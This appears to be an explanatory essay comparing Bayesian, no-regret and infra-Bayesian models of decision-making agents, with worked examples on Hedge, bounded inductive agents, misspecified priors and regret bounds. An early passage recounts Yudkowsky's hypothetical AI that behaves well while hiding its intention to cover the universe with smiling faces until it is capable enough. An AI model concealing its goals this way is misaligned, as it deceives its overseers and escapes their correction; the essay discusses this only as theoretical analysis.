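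Steinhardt isn't persuaded by Wald's theorem or by money-pump arguments. The theorem implies that for any given rule, some Bayesian rule does at least as well, but it doesn't identify a good one. An undominated rule can still perform badly, and he would prefer a dominated rule that comes close to the best. He compares money-pump arguments to telling a trader whose program is about to earn thousands of dollars to first check that no subset of its trades could lose money.

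His last argument is that exact Bayesian calculation can take far more computation than a non-Bayesian method. Suppose we want to recover an unknown list of numbers, mostly zeros, from observations that are each a weighted sum of the numbers, with known random weights. A Bayesian has a clear prior here, but an exact calculation must consider every possible set of nonzero positions. If 10 of 1,000 positions are nonzero, there are about 10²³ such sets. A standard non-Bayesian method fits the observations while penalizing the sum of the numbers' absolute values. With enough observations, it almost certainly finds the exact list quickly.

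Yudkowsky replied that Bayesianism is the background theory that should explain why any successful algorithm works, not a set of algorithms itself. In his view, the fast method finds the peak of a Bayesian probability distribution more efficiently. He would give up the theory only if it gave a wrong answer despite unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. This reply seems right about the ideal, but it gives less support to the expected-utility model as a description of real systems, which lack that computing power and prior knowledge.

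Yudkowsky's other reply is harder for the regret model to answer. He imagines an AI that maximizes smiles. For a long time it does this by making people happy, and its record is excellent. It hides its intentions until it is capable enough to cover the universe with tiny smiling faces. No guarantee based on its past behavior would prevent this.

Steinhardt suggested giving the AI the extra action of asking its programmers, with a small fixed penalty such as 0.001. The AI would ask while it was uncertain and gradually act more on its own. He admitted that this was only a sketch and would need a bound on the regret of the other actions. He also argued that nobody can act safely without some assumptions, because without them even moving a speck of dust might make the universe explode. A Bayesian gives that hypothesis a low probability, which Steinhardt thought draws attention away from which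 assumptions are reasonable.

Later work has made the two approaches harder to separate. Xu and Zeevi's *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* describes algorithms that construct new beliefs in each round and use Bayesian posteriors to choose actions. The algorithms need no prior and work against adversarial payoffs, and their "algorithmic beliefs" are tools for reducing regret. The tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) similarly derives prediction methods from a stated objective and view of what is predictable. Bayesian calculation can therefore be useful even where the probabilities don't express what anyone believes about the world.

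### Agents with limited computing power

Bayesian decision theory normally assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows the answer to every mathematical and logical question. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a choice between 0.6 for certain and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under the theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly. An agent that can't calculate it should surely take the 0.6, but the theory doesn't explain why.

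Omniscience can also lead to contradictions. In a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would also know which one it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other.

Their alternative is a bounded inductive agent, which learns from a sequence of decisions. In each round, every hypothesis in some class recommends an option and promises a reward. The hypotheses might be all programs that run within a time limit. The agent chooses an option and gives its own estimate of the reward. It must meet two conditions:

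- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose each round offers a choice between a new, distant digit of π and a sure payment x, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true of similar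 hypotheses with promises closer to 0.5, so the agent's estimate must be at least 0.5 in the limit.

The agent's estimate must therefore approach or exceed the larger of x and 0.5, and the first condition requires the agent to earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the digit in nearly every round where x is below 0.5, and the sure payment in nearly every round where x is above 0.5. The agent learns to treat the digits like fair coin tosses without a prior over them. For the same reason, it takes the sure 1/2 in the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

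Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its balance if that is lower. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. A small allowance lets each of them bid again eventually, but the total allowance per round shrinks toward zero, so it doesn't distort the estimates in the long run. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, one hypothesis could simulate the agent, promise a reward of 1 and always recommend a different action, and the agent would never test it.

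This theory supports only part of the regret model. A bounded inductive agent has no prior, and we judge it relative to a class of hypotheses. But the researchers reject the idea that rational agents must have low regret. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, no deterministic agent can earn more than one that always takes the sure 1/2, yet that agent has a regret of 1/2 per round because the other option would have paid 1.

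They also describe a problem in which low regret is harmful. One option pays 0.25 plus half the probability that the agent chooses it. The other pays that amount plus a quarter of the same probability. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes the second earns 0.25 and has no regret. The first agent would do better on policy regret, which counts the effect of an agent's policy on the payoffs.

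### No-regret play in games

Game theorists who treat low regret as a minimum standard for sensible play can make predictions about a game without specifying what the players believe about each other. Their central result, that low-regret play converges to coarse correlated equilibrium, has a short proof.

Suppose every player has an average regret of at most ε after T rounds, and we pick one of those rounds at random. A player's expected payoff in that round is its average payoff over the game. If it had committed to a fixed action beforehand, its expected payoff would be that action's average payoff against the others' actual moves. By the definition of regret, the player would gain at most ε by committing. As ε goes to zero, the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, though the players may still change their behavior from round to round. *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated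 Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) states this convergence result for any number of players.

In some games this is a strong prediction. In matching pennies, either always playing heads or always playing tails would have won at least half the rounds, so a no-regret player wins at least half in the long run against any opponent. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 5, suppose that defecting always earns at least 1 point more than cooperating against the same move. Each cooperation then adds at least 1 to the regret. Hedge's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 294, so Hedge cooperates in at most about 294 rounds in expectation.

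Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two bounded inductive agents can settle close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with one fixed action. One such pattern is mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

In other games, low external regret allows strange behavior. Suppose two friends each go to a café or a park every day, and meeting is worth 10 to each. Each can also pick up a free dollar on the way, worth 1. They meet at the café and the park on alternate days and never take the dollar, so each earns 10 per day. The best fixed action is to take the dollar and always go to the same place, which would earn an average of 6 per day. Both friends therefore have negative regret, even though they could earn more every day by taking the dollar.

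A stricter standard, having no internal regret, rules this out. Internal regret is what a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they played the first. The friends would each earn 11 if they took the dollar whenever they now leave it. Barakat shows that players with no internal regret approach a correlated equilibrium, where no such replacement helps. The lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* give a similar three-action game in which switching between two joint moves is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one.

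Hedge would soon learn to take the dollar, because going to the same place with the dollar earns 1 more every day. The regret bound alone doesn't predict this, whereas we could predict from a complete prior and utility function whether the friends take the money. Game theorists accept the less detailed prediction because their conclusions then hold for every algorithm that meets the bound.

### Where a regret bound says little

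Regret bounds are weak for short sequences. The table gives Hedge's bound per round for payoffs between 0 and 1, with the learning rate set for the number of rounds.

| Rounds | 2 actions | 1 billion actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.03 |

A regret bound above 1 guarantees nothing, because no agent can lose more than 1 per round. The gambler with a billion advisers therefore has no guarantee for the first ten races. The bound also doesn't help with a single decision between two actions, since choosing by coin toss already limits expected regret to at most 0.5.

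Rare disasters cause a similar problem even in long sequences. Hedge's regret bound is proportional to the range of possible payoffs. If ordinary decisions have at most 1 point at stake but one possible mistake loses a million, the bound for two actions over 10,000 rounds is about 59 million points. An agent could make that mistake dozens of times and still stay within the bound. This is the main reason regret bounds don't resolve Yudkowsky's example.

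The guarantee also depends on timely feedback. If results arrive up to 100 rounds late, an agent can run 100 copies of Hedge and use each one every hundredth round. This multiplies the bound by 10, to about 589 over 10,000 rounds with two actions. If the delay has no limit, no fixed number of copies is enough, and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) shows that consistency is impossible. The paper's algorithm still converges to Bayes-optimal behavior on any subsequence where some expert's predictions are Bayes-optimal, but the bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

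Low regret is easy to achieve when the comparator class is weak. Suppose rain and dry weather alternate in the umbrella problem. Always carrying the umbrella earns 2 per day and has no external regret, but following the pattern earns 2 on rainy days and 3 on dry ones, or 2.5 on average. We can fix this by adding to the class every rule that depends on the last three days' weather. There are 256 such rules, and for payoffs between 0 and 1 the regret bound over 10,000 rounds is only about 167. For rules that depend on the last ten days, it is about 1,884.

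The comparison class can't keep growing indefinitely. If it contains every possible sequence of two actions, Hedge's regret bound is about 0.59 per round however long the game lasts, which is a worse guarantee than tossing a coin gives. Someone therefore has to decide which patterns to include, much as a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

Steinhardt handles an infinite class, such as all computer programs, by giving shorter programs more weight at the start, which makes a regret minimizer even more like a Bayesian. If a 1,000-bit program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent needs about 35,000 rounds before its average regret relative to that program is guaranteed to be below 0.1. Running every program is also no more feasible for a regret minimizer than for a Bayesian. But the starting weights only affect how fast the agent catches up with each program, so the guarantee holds even if the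 data weren't generated according to those weights.

### Menu-dependence in one-shot minimax regret

Critics of regret often mean a different rule, minimax regret for single decisions. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, motivate it with a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering cupcakes. The robot can continue, go back for new ones, or accept some loss of utility to check how many are broken. To maximize expected utility, it should check if it gives equal probabilities to a short and a long fall, go back if it gives 51% to a long fall, and continue if it gives 51% to a short one. A robot with no idea how far it fell has no reason to prefer any of these probabilities, and under minimax regret it should check.

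A drawback of the regret model is that adding an option the agent doesn't choose can change which option it does choose. This can happen even with only two possible states, if the agent must pick an act without randomizing.

| Act | Payoffs in the two states | Largest regret, choosing from A and B | Largest regret, choosing from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 3, 6 | 7 | 7 |
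| C | 0, 9 | not available | 10 |

With only A and B available, the rule picks A. Adding C raises the best possible payoff in the second state from 6 to 9, which increases A's regret there. The rule now picks B, although C is the worst of the three by the rule's own measure. Anyone who controls which options are available could use this to steer the agent.

The example depends on the ban on randomizing. Choosing A with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.7 dominates B, with expected payoffs of 3 and 6.3. Halpern and Leung don't assume that agents can mix acts freely, since randomizing may be difficult or impossible for them.

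Their axioms show that minimax regret gives up a property of expected utility, that the ranking of two acts never depends on the rest of the menu. Within a fixed menu, both rules give preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous, and that satisfy independence when we mix every act on the menu with the same extra act. Under minimax regret, the ranking of two acts is sure to stay the same when options are added only in special cases, such as when each act's outcome is the same in every state, or when the added options are never strictly better in any state than everything already available. C is strictly better than A and B in the second state, so it can change their ranking.

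Menu-dependence comes from ranking options by their worst-case regret, not from regret itself. If the first state has probability p, adding C raises the expected regret of both A and B by 3(1 − p), so their order stays the same. Halpern and Leung note that minimizing expected regret under a single probability distribution always gives the same ranking as maximizing expected utility.

No-regret learning mostly avoids the problem for a similar reason. On any given sequence of states, adding C to the comparator class changes the benchmark by the same amount for every strategy, so it can't reverse the order of two strategies. It also doesn't change the ratio of Hedge's weights on A and B, which depends only on their past payoffs and the learning rate. If each state occurs half the time, A earns 5 per round on average, while B and C each earn 4.5, so Hedge eventually gives A more weight than B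 whether or not C is available. The problem returns if a designer chooses the whole algorithm to minimize worst-case regret, since that is a one-shot minimax choice among strategies.

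## Agents whose hypotheses leave out the true environment

Steinhardt objected that the guarantees of Bayesian methods hold only if the prior describes how the data arise. A prior is misspecified when none of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment. If the true environment has any positive prior probability, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that the agent's predictions eventually match what happens under the policy it follows. Brittany Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that this isn't guaranteed when the prior is misspecified.

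Even a very capable agent will probably have a misspecified prior, because the world is much larger than the agent. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would have an astronomical number of states and take far more computation than the agent has. The world also contains the agent, so a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, which, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), would have to be as big as the whole agent. Other agents create a similar problem. If a rival has a perfect model of the agent, the agent can't have a perfect model of the rival, because that model would contain a perfect model of the agent itself. Making the agent more capable doesn't solve the self-modeling problem, since the self it has to model grows too.

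A commenter on Gelb's post objected that an agent can identify a process it could never simulate. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the agent can find out which function it has by submitting a network of n points that are all connected. The first function would return n and the second would return 1. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that people could write down a class of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that also contains an exact description of the universe.

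### A guesser with two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent guesses in each round whether the outcome will be 0 or 1, and earns a point for each correct guess. It believes that 1 occurs with probability either 0.9 or 0.4, and at first it finds these equally likely. In fact, 1 occurs with probability 0.6.

Each 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.9 hypothesis by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and each 0 multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.4 hypothesis by 0.6/0.1 = 6. In ten typical rounds, with six 1s and four 0s, the odds shift toward the 0.4 hypothesis by a factor of 6⁴/2.25⁶, or about 10. After 100 rounds, they are typically about ten billion to one in its favor. The agent therefore guesses 0 and is right 40% of the time, while always guessing 1 would be right 60% of the time and earn about 200 more points over 1,000 rounds. Hedge's regret bound for the same problem is about 19 points.

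More data only make the agent more confident. Its posterior settles on the hypothesis with the lowest relative entropy from the truth, which for a true probability p and a hypothesis q is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is 0.08 for the 0.4 hypothesis and 0.31 for the 0.9 hypothesis. The 0.9 hypothesis does badly because it gives 0 only a 10% chance, when 0s occur 40% of the time. But the best guess depends only on whether 1 is more likely than 0, and the 0.9 hypothesis is right about that. The agent makes the same mistake whenever the true probability is between 0.5 and about 0.69.

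The agent does have a regret guarantee for logarithmic loss. Bayesian updating is Hedge with that loss, so on any sequence the total loss of the agent's predictions is within ln 2 of the better hypothesis's. But the agent earns points for correct guesses, not for accurate probabilities. If it shifted weight between the hypotheses according to the points their recommended guesses would have earned, it would be running Hedge on those points and would stay within 19 points of the better hypothesis.

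### Bayesian replies

One reply is to use a richer prior. If the agent starts by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after seeing k ones in n rounds it gives a 1 in the next round a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Its estimate now settles on 0.6, and it guesses correctly.

But it still assumes that the rounds are independent. Gelb gives the example of a coin that lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, with each run twice as long as the one before. At the end of each run, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't appear in the next run. An agent that guesses the side the rule favors is wrong about a third of the time. One that always guesses the previous outcome would be wrong only about 10 times in the first 1,023 tosses.

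One could keep adding patterns until the prior includes every computable one. Solomonoff's universal prior does this by giving positive weight to every program that generates predictions, and more weight to shorter programs. An agent with this prior is misspecified only if no program describes its environment.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Vanessa Kosoy argues that any Bayesian agent we could actually build has a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, because the agent can only work with hypotheses of low complexity. She gives the example of an infinite sequence in which half the bits follow a simple rule, such as always being 0, and the rest may be uncomputable. The agent should be able to learn the rule without forming any beliefs about the other bits.

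The universal prior passes this test. According to David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a predictor with this prior learns the regular bits whatever the other bits are. Matolcsi says it is unknown whether the predictor also succeeds when the regular bits are instead random with a fixed bias, but he guesses that it does.

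No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so an agent that used it would not be among its own hypotheses, which are all computable. If two such agents shared an environment, each agent's hypotheses would therefore leave out the true environment, because it contains the other agent. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) avoids this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that reports what programs will probably output, even when those programs use the same device. A Bayesian agent with this oracle can give positive probability to environments that contain equally powerful Bayesian agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents that are part of the environment they predict.

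These results weaken the claim that self-reference rules out a Bayesian ideal, but real systems have no such oracle.

A more practical reply is that a sensible agent checks its model. After 100 rounds of the guessing game, the agent has seen about 60 ones, while its favored hypothesis predicts 40 with a standard deviation of about 5. A statistician would notice the discrepancy and look for another hypothesis, and a capable AI system presumably would too.

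An agent's original prior and utility function give it no reason to check its model against the data and revise it. If every hypothesis the agent considers is wrong, its expected-utility calculation still assigns no value to finding one outside the list. An agent that revises its model may do very well, but we can no longer predict its choices from its original prior. A check can also miss the error. For example, if it counts only how often 0s and 1s occur, an alternating sequence matches a fair coin perfectly. Even a check that would find the error comes too late if the agent's first mistake is irreversible.

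### What a comparator class can leave out

The regret model has a similar problem. When rain and dry weather alternated in the umbrella problem, an agent could have no regret without noticing the pattern if its regret was measured only against fixed actions. A Bayesian with even one hypothesis that the weather alternates would soon have acted on the pattern.

Adding rules that depend on recent outcomes solves that problem, but some patterns will still be missing. For example, no rule based only on the last ten outcomes captures a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position, meaning a position not divisible by any square number larger than 1.

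However, when a comparator class omits a good policy, Hedge still does nearly as well as the best policy in the class, even if it never finds the omitted one. An agent whose prior omits the true environment may reject even the most useful of its hypotheses, as the guesser did. This difference favors the regret model when sequences are long and payoffs are bounded.

The advantage depends on a bound that holds for every sequence. Many results in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from rewards, bound regret only for environments in some class. Matolcsi shows that such a bound can guarantee little outside the class. Suppose one action always loses a point and the other loses nothing, and we require low regret only when the agent's observations are independent random draws. The agent could take the losing action until its observations stop alternating between 0 and 1, then switch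 to the other action forever. This loses two points on average if the observations are fair coin tosses, but a point in every round if they always alternate.

Here the expected-utility model can guarantee more. If the agent is sure that its actions don't affect its observations, and its prior doesn't rule out any finite sequence, then maximizing expected utility means never choosing the costly action. But this guarantee can also fail if the agent thinks its actions might affect its observations. Matolcsi imagines observations that spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a long run of rewards if the agent takes the costly action until a certain round. The agent complies, the rewards don't arrive, and the observations then spell out an apology and a larger promise. With a suitably strange prior, the agent keeps complying for a substantial part of its life, even though it could have safely learned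 each hypothesis it considers.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a third position, infra-Bayesianism, to deal with misspecified priors. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) describes it as building on imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of just one. A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" becomes the set of all distributions in which the even bits are 0, whatever probabilities they assign to the odd bits.

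The agent chooses as follows:

1. For each action, it takes the set of distributions over outcomes that a hypothesis allows. The set is convex, so it includes every mixture of its members.
2. It calculates the action's expected utility under each distribution and keeps the lowest value.
3. If it has several hypotheses, it averages these lowest values, weighted by the prior probability of each hypothesis.
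4. It takes the action with the highest result.

Suppose one slot machine pays a point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An agent that maximizes its lowest expected payoff chooses the second machine, because 0.4 is higher than 0.3. If every set of distributions the agent considers contains only one, this rule is ordinary expected-utility maximization. The agent always has a utility function, and it usually has a prior over sets of distributions. Because it scores each action separately, adding an option can't reverse its ranking of two others, although it can under minimax regret.

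Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. Omega, a very good predictor, can ask either of two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. The player may answer yes, answer no, or refuse to bet. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega always asks a question the player will get wrong, if there is one. The player would get both right only a quarter of the time, so betting loses 47.5 cents on average.

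Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer doesn't affect which question Omega asks. Under any single distribution he adopts, either yes or no has at least an even chance of being correct, so some bet seems to earn at least 5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way that Omega's choice might depend on the true answers. Each bet has a negative expected payoff in the worst case, so she refuses to bet.

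Bob could also refuse if he had a hypothesis in which Omega's choice depends on his answer. Hedge might do no better than Bob if Omega can predict its random draws. Suppose Hedge answers yes half the time and no the other half. If Omega had asked the same questions, always answering yes would have earned 5 cents per round, so Hedge would not favor refusing. Minimizing policy regret would favor refusing, because policy regret accounts for how Omega would have changed its questions to beat either fixed answer.

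Learning also requires a different update rule. Kosoy notes that updating each distribution in the set by Bayes's rule makes the agent dynamically inconsistent, so it abandons plans it was right to make.

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If a ball drawn from the urn is yellow, the agent gets a point. If not, the agent learns this and then gets a point for correctly naming the ball's color. Planning to say "black" guarantees a two-thirds chance of a point, because it earns one on all 60 black and yellow balls, while planning to say "red" guarantees only a one-third chance. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution, the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds, while the chance of red is at least one third, so the agent says "red" instead.

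For each distribution, the infra-Bayesian update records the expected payoff from the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), this record is a number that the agent adds to the distribution's later expected payoffs. A distribution with few black balls has many yellow ones, so it gets a large addition. "Black" then still has a value of two thirds under every distribution, and the agent keeps to its plan.

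### Regret bounds for sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesian agents also have regret bounds, but with a different benchmark. Let f(a) be the lowest expected reward that a hypothesis allows for action a. Appel and Kosoy define regret over T rounds as

Regret = T · maxₐ f(a) − the agent's expected total reward

The agent's regret on a hypothesis is the most its reward can fall short of what that hypothesis guarantees, across all environments consistent with the hypothesis. These include environments that change over time and react to the agent's earlier actions. The agent doesn't know in advance which hypotheses are true. If several are, low regret on all of them means earning nearly as much reward as the most favorable one guarantees.

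Suppose the agent guesses bits, and the hypothesis is that every fourth bit is 0 and nature chooses the others after seeing each guess. The most the agent can guarantee is then to get a quarter of the bits right. An agent with low regret must get nearly that many right in the long run, whatever the other bits are and however complex the process that generates them. But tossing a coin would get about half the bits right on a sequence that didn't depend on the guesses.

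Their algorithm forecasts with a kind of prediction market, similar to the auction that bounded inductive agents use. Each hypothesis bets against the market's forecast when the two disagree, and the algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a true hypothesis kept disagreeing with the market, it would eventually win more than that total, so the disagreement must fade. Error is measured by squared Hellinger distance, which is at most 1 per round. With 1,000 hypotheses, the market's total error relative to a true one stays below about 12 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

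However, a forecast can be accurate relative to a set of distributions and still overestimate rewards. If a true hypothesis implies only that an action pays at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with it even when the action always pays 0.8. The market therefore includes a pessimistic trader that profits whenever its forecasts overestimate rewards. The algorithm then randomizes among actions so that it either earns a reward close to the benchmark or learns which hypotheses to reject.

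Appel and Kosoy apply this to tasks that consist of T episodes, each with H steps, S possible states and A actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, their regret bound is

H√(S³AT)

The earlier bound grew with T^(2/3), and the new one grows with √T. To halve the average regret per episode, an agent now needs about four times as many episodes instead of eight. For robust linear bandits, a second class of problems, the new bound also grows with √T and improves the dependence on the number of dimensions. But the algorithms are not computationally efficient. The paper leaves open whether any fast algorithm achieves regret of order √T on the episodic tasks, and its general upper and lower bounds don't match.

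These bounds still require at least one hypothesis to be true, but this is much easier to satisfy than before because a hypothesis can be true without describing the whole environment. A hypothesis that allows any environment is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward. The designer therefore has to include hypotheses that are both true and specific enough to be useful.

An infra-Bayesian agent may also have high regret against the best action in hindsight (external regret). Appel and Kosoy reject this benchmark because earlier work showed that, for some of these problems, external regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

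### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only small problems in which its actions don't change the state of the environment. When they gave it a single distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test environments.

They then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on the two slot machines, where the first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process may change these probabilities in every round. The agent always chose the second machine and had lower worst-case regret than Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. But the researchers note that a Bayesian agent that considered all combinations equally likely would also choose the second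 machine.

The infra-Bayesian agent keeps choosing the second machine even if the first pays more in every round. Aryal and colleagues call this correct, since an adversary could make the first machine look attractive and then lower its payoff. The no-regret algorithm Exp3 would do better here, as long as the environment sets the probabilities before each random draw. Over 10,000 rounds, Exp3 earns at least about 3,833 points, close to the 4,000 that the infra-Bayesian agent is guaranteed. If the machines always paid with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the infra-Bayesian agent would earn 3,000 points less than it would by always choosing the first machine, while Exp3 would fall short by at most about 167.

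Their main experiment adds a trap. One arm gives a point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world, pulling the better arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The regrets they report imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run lasts 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but assigns no probabilities to whether the world is safe or risky.

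| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior usually pulls the trapped arm until the first catastrophe reveals that the world is risky. A variant that acts on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs does about as badly, with a median regret of 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution leads it to choose the worse arm in nearly every round.

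Aryal and colleagues call the bad prior misspecified, but it gives risky worlds a probability of 1%, so the experiment tests a badly calibrated prior rather than a missing hypothesis. The prior also doesn't need to be very accurate for the agent to avoid the trap. Once the agent knows which arm is better, that arm's expected payoff is 0.7 minus 10 times the probability of a risky world, compared with 0.3 for the other arm. A Bayesian will therefore avoid the trap if it gives risky worlds a probability above 4%. As with other rare disasters, Hedge's regret bound is too loose to help. For 100 rounds it is about 5,900 points, while pulling the trapped arm every time gives an expected regret of only 960.

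Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent followed the best policy, leaving the dollar whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

### Matolcsi's criticism

Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism and concluded that its guarantees for general environments improve on the classical ones but are still weak. His main point is that low regret limits an agent's total losses but does not require it to behave sensibly in any particular situation.

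His examples show that the guarantee still rules out some wasteful behavior. Suppose the agent loses a point whenever it observes a 1, and the sequence has a 1 at every square-free position, which is about 61% of them. The agent has no hypothesis that describes this sequence exactly, but it does have one on which every position divisible by 4 or 9 holds a 0 and the rest can hold either 0 or 1. Under this hypothesis, up to two thirds of the positions could hold a 1, so the worst-case loss is about 0.67 points per round. Now suppose the agent also wastes a point in every round for as long as its observations match the square-free sequence. The hypothesis allows that sequence, on which the agent would lose about 1.61 points per round. This would be high regret, so an agent with low regret for this hypothesis can't behave this way.

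But a quirk that wasted only 0.05 per round could survive, because nature would have to give up about 0.06 per round to trigger it. The guarantee rules out only mistakes that lose the agent more than it gains from good luck its hypotheses leave unexplained. In Matolcsi's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and it assumes the worst about everything else. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, and together these are worth more to it than avoiding a burn. None of its hypotheses explains why nature would allow this, so the guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove.

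One possible fix is to add hypotheses under which the rest of the world causes the agent at most some average loss. Matolcsi doubts that this works. If the average is over a fixed number of rounds, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck can refute every such hypothesis. If the average is over the agent's whole life, the agent may have to spend much of its life testing such a hypothesis.

A commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only to explore, when some plausible hypothesis implied a benefit. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already finished exploring. The commenter then tried to state a stricter requirement that would rule out the behavior, but withdrew one version as inconsistent. The commenter also suggested that an agent with a rich enough prior may always have to test the stove occasionally.

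They also disagreed about whether a suitable set of hypotheses exists. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could show that a set small enough for a real agent would be detailed enough to prevent such failures. According to the reply, a rich but manageable prior is a natural assumption, partly because simple deep-learning algorithms already work well across many domains. Appel and Kosoy's later bounds show that agents can learn faster from hypotheses of this kind, but these bounds also limit only the total reward, so they don't settle the stove problem.

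## Whether observed behavior can tell the two models apart

To tell which model describes a real system, we need situations in which the two predict different choices, and these are surprisingly hard to find.

### Where the models agree

With logarithmic loss and a learning rate of 1, Hedge's weights are Bayesian posterior probabilities. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls Hedge's starting weights a prior and its updated weights a posterior for other losses too.

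The Bayesian's regret guarantee under logarithmic loss has a short proof. As de Rooij and colleagues note, the sum of the weights before any rescaling is the probability the Bayesian gave to the whole sequence of data. This sum is at least as large as any one hypothesis's prior weight times the probability that hypothesis gave to the data. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the Bayesian's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most ln(1/prior weight). With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, this bound is 6.9, however long the sequence.

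A similar overlap appears when agents choose actions. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) describes Caplin and Martin's test of whether choices fit an agent that updates on some private information by Bayes's rule and maximizes expected utility. For a given utility function, the choices pass exactly when replacing every use of one action with another would never raise utility. This is also the condition for having no internal regret, which the two friends failed to meet by never picking up the dollar. So if we know the payoffs and have a long record of choices, testing for Bayesian rationality and testing for internal regret involve the same calculation.

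*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) connects the models from the other direction. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which it gives a 70% chance of rain. The paper proves that an agent that acts on forecasts meeting a strict version of this standard has no swap regret, which means it couldn't have gained by switching to a different action every time it took a particular one. Against an opponent who could otherwise predict the agent's actions, these forecasts must be random.

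### Low regret from next-token prediction

Mohri and colleagues ask when an agent that uses a next-token predictor's forecasts to choose each action has low regret. A next-token predictor, such as a language model, takes a sequence and gives a probability for each possible next item. Here the items are states of the environment.

If the agent always chooses an exact best response, no predictor can guarantee low regret. Such an agent is deterministic, so for some payoff function and sequence of states its average regret is at least half a point per round.

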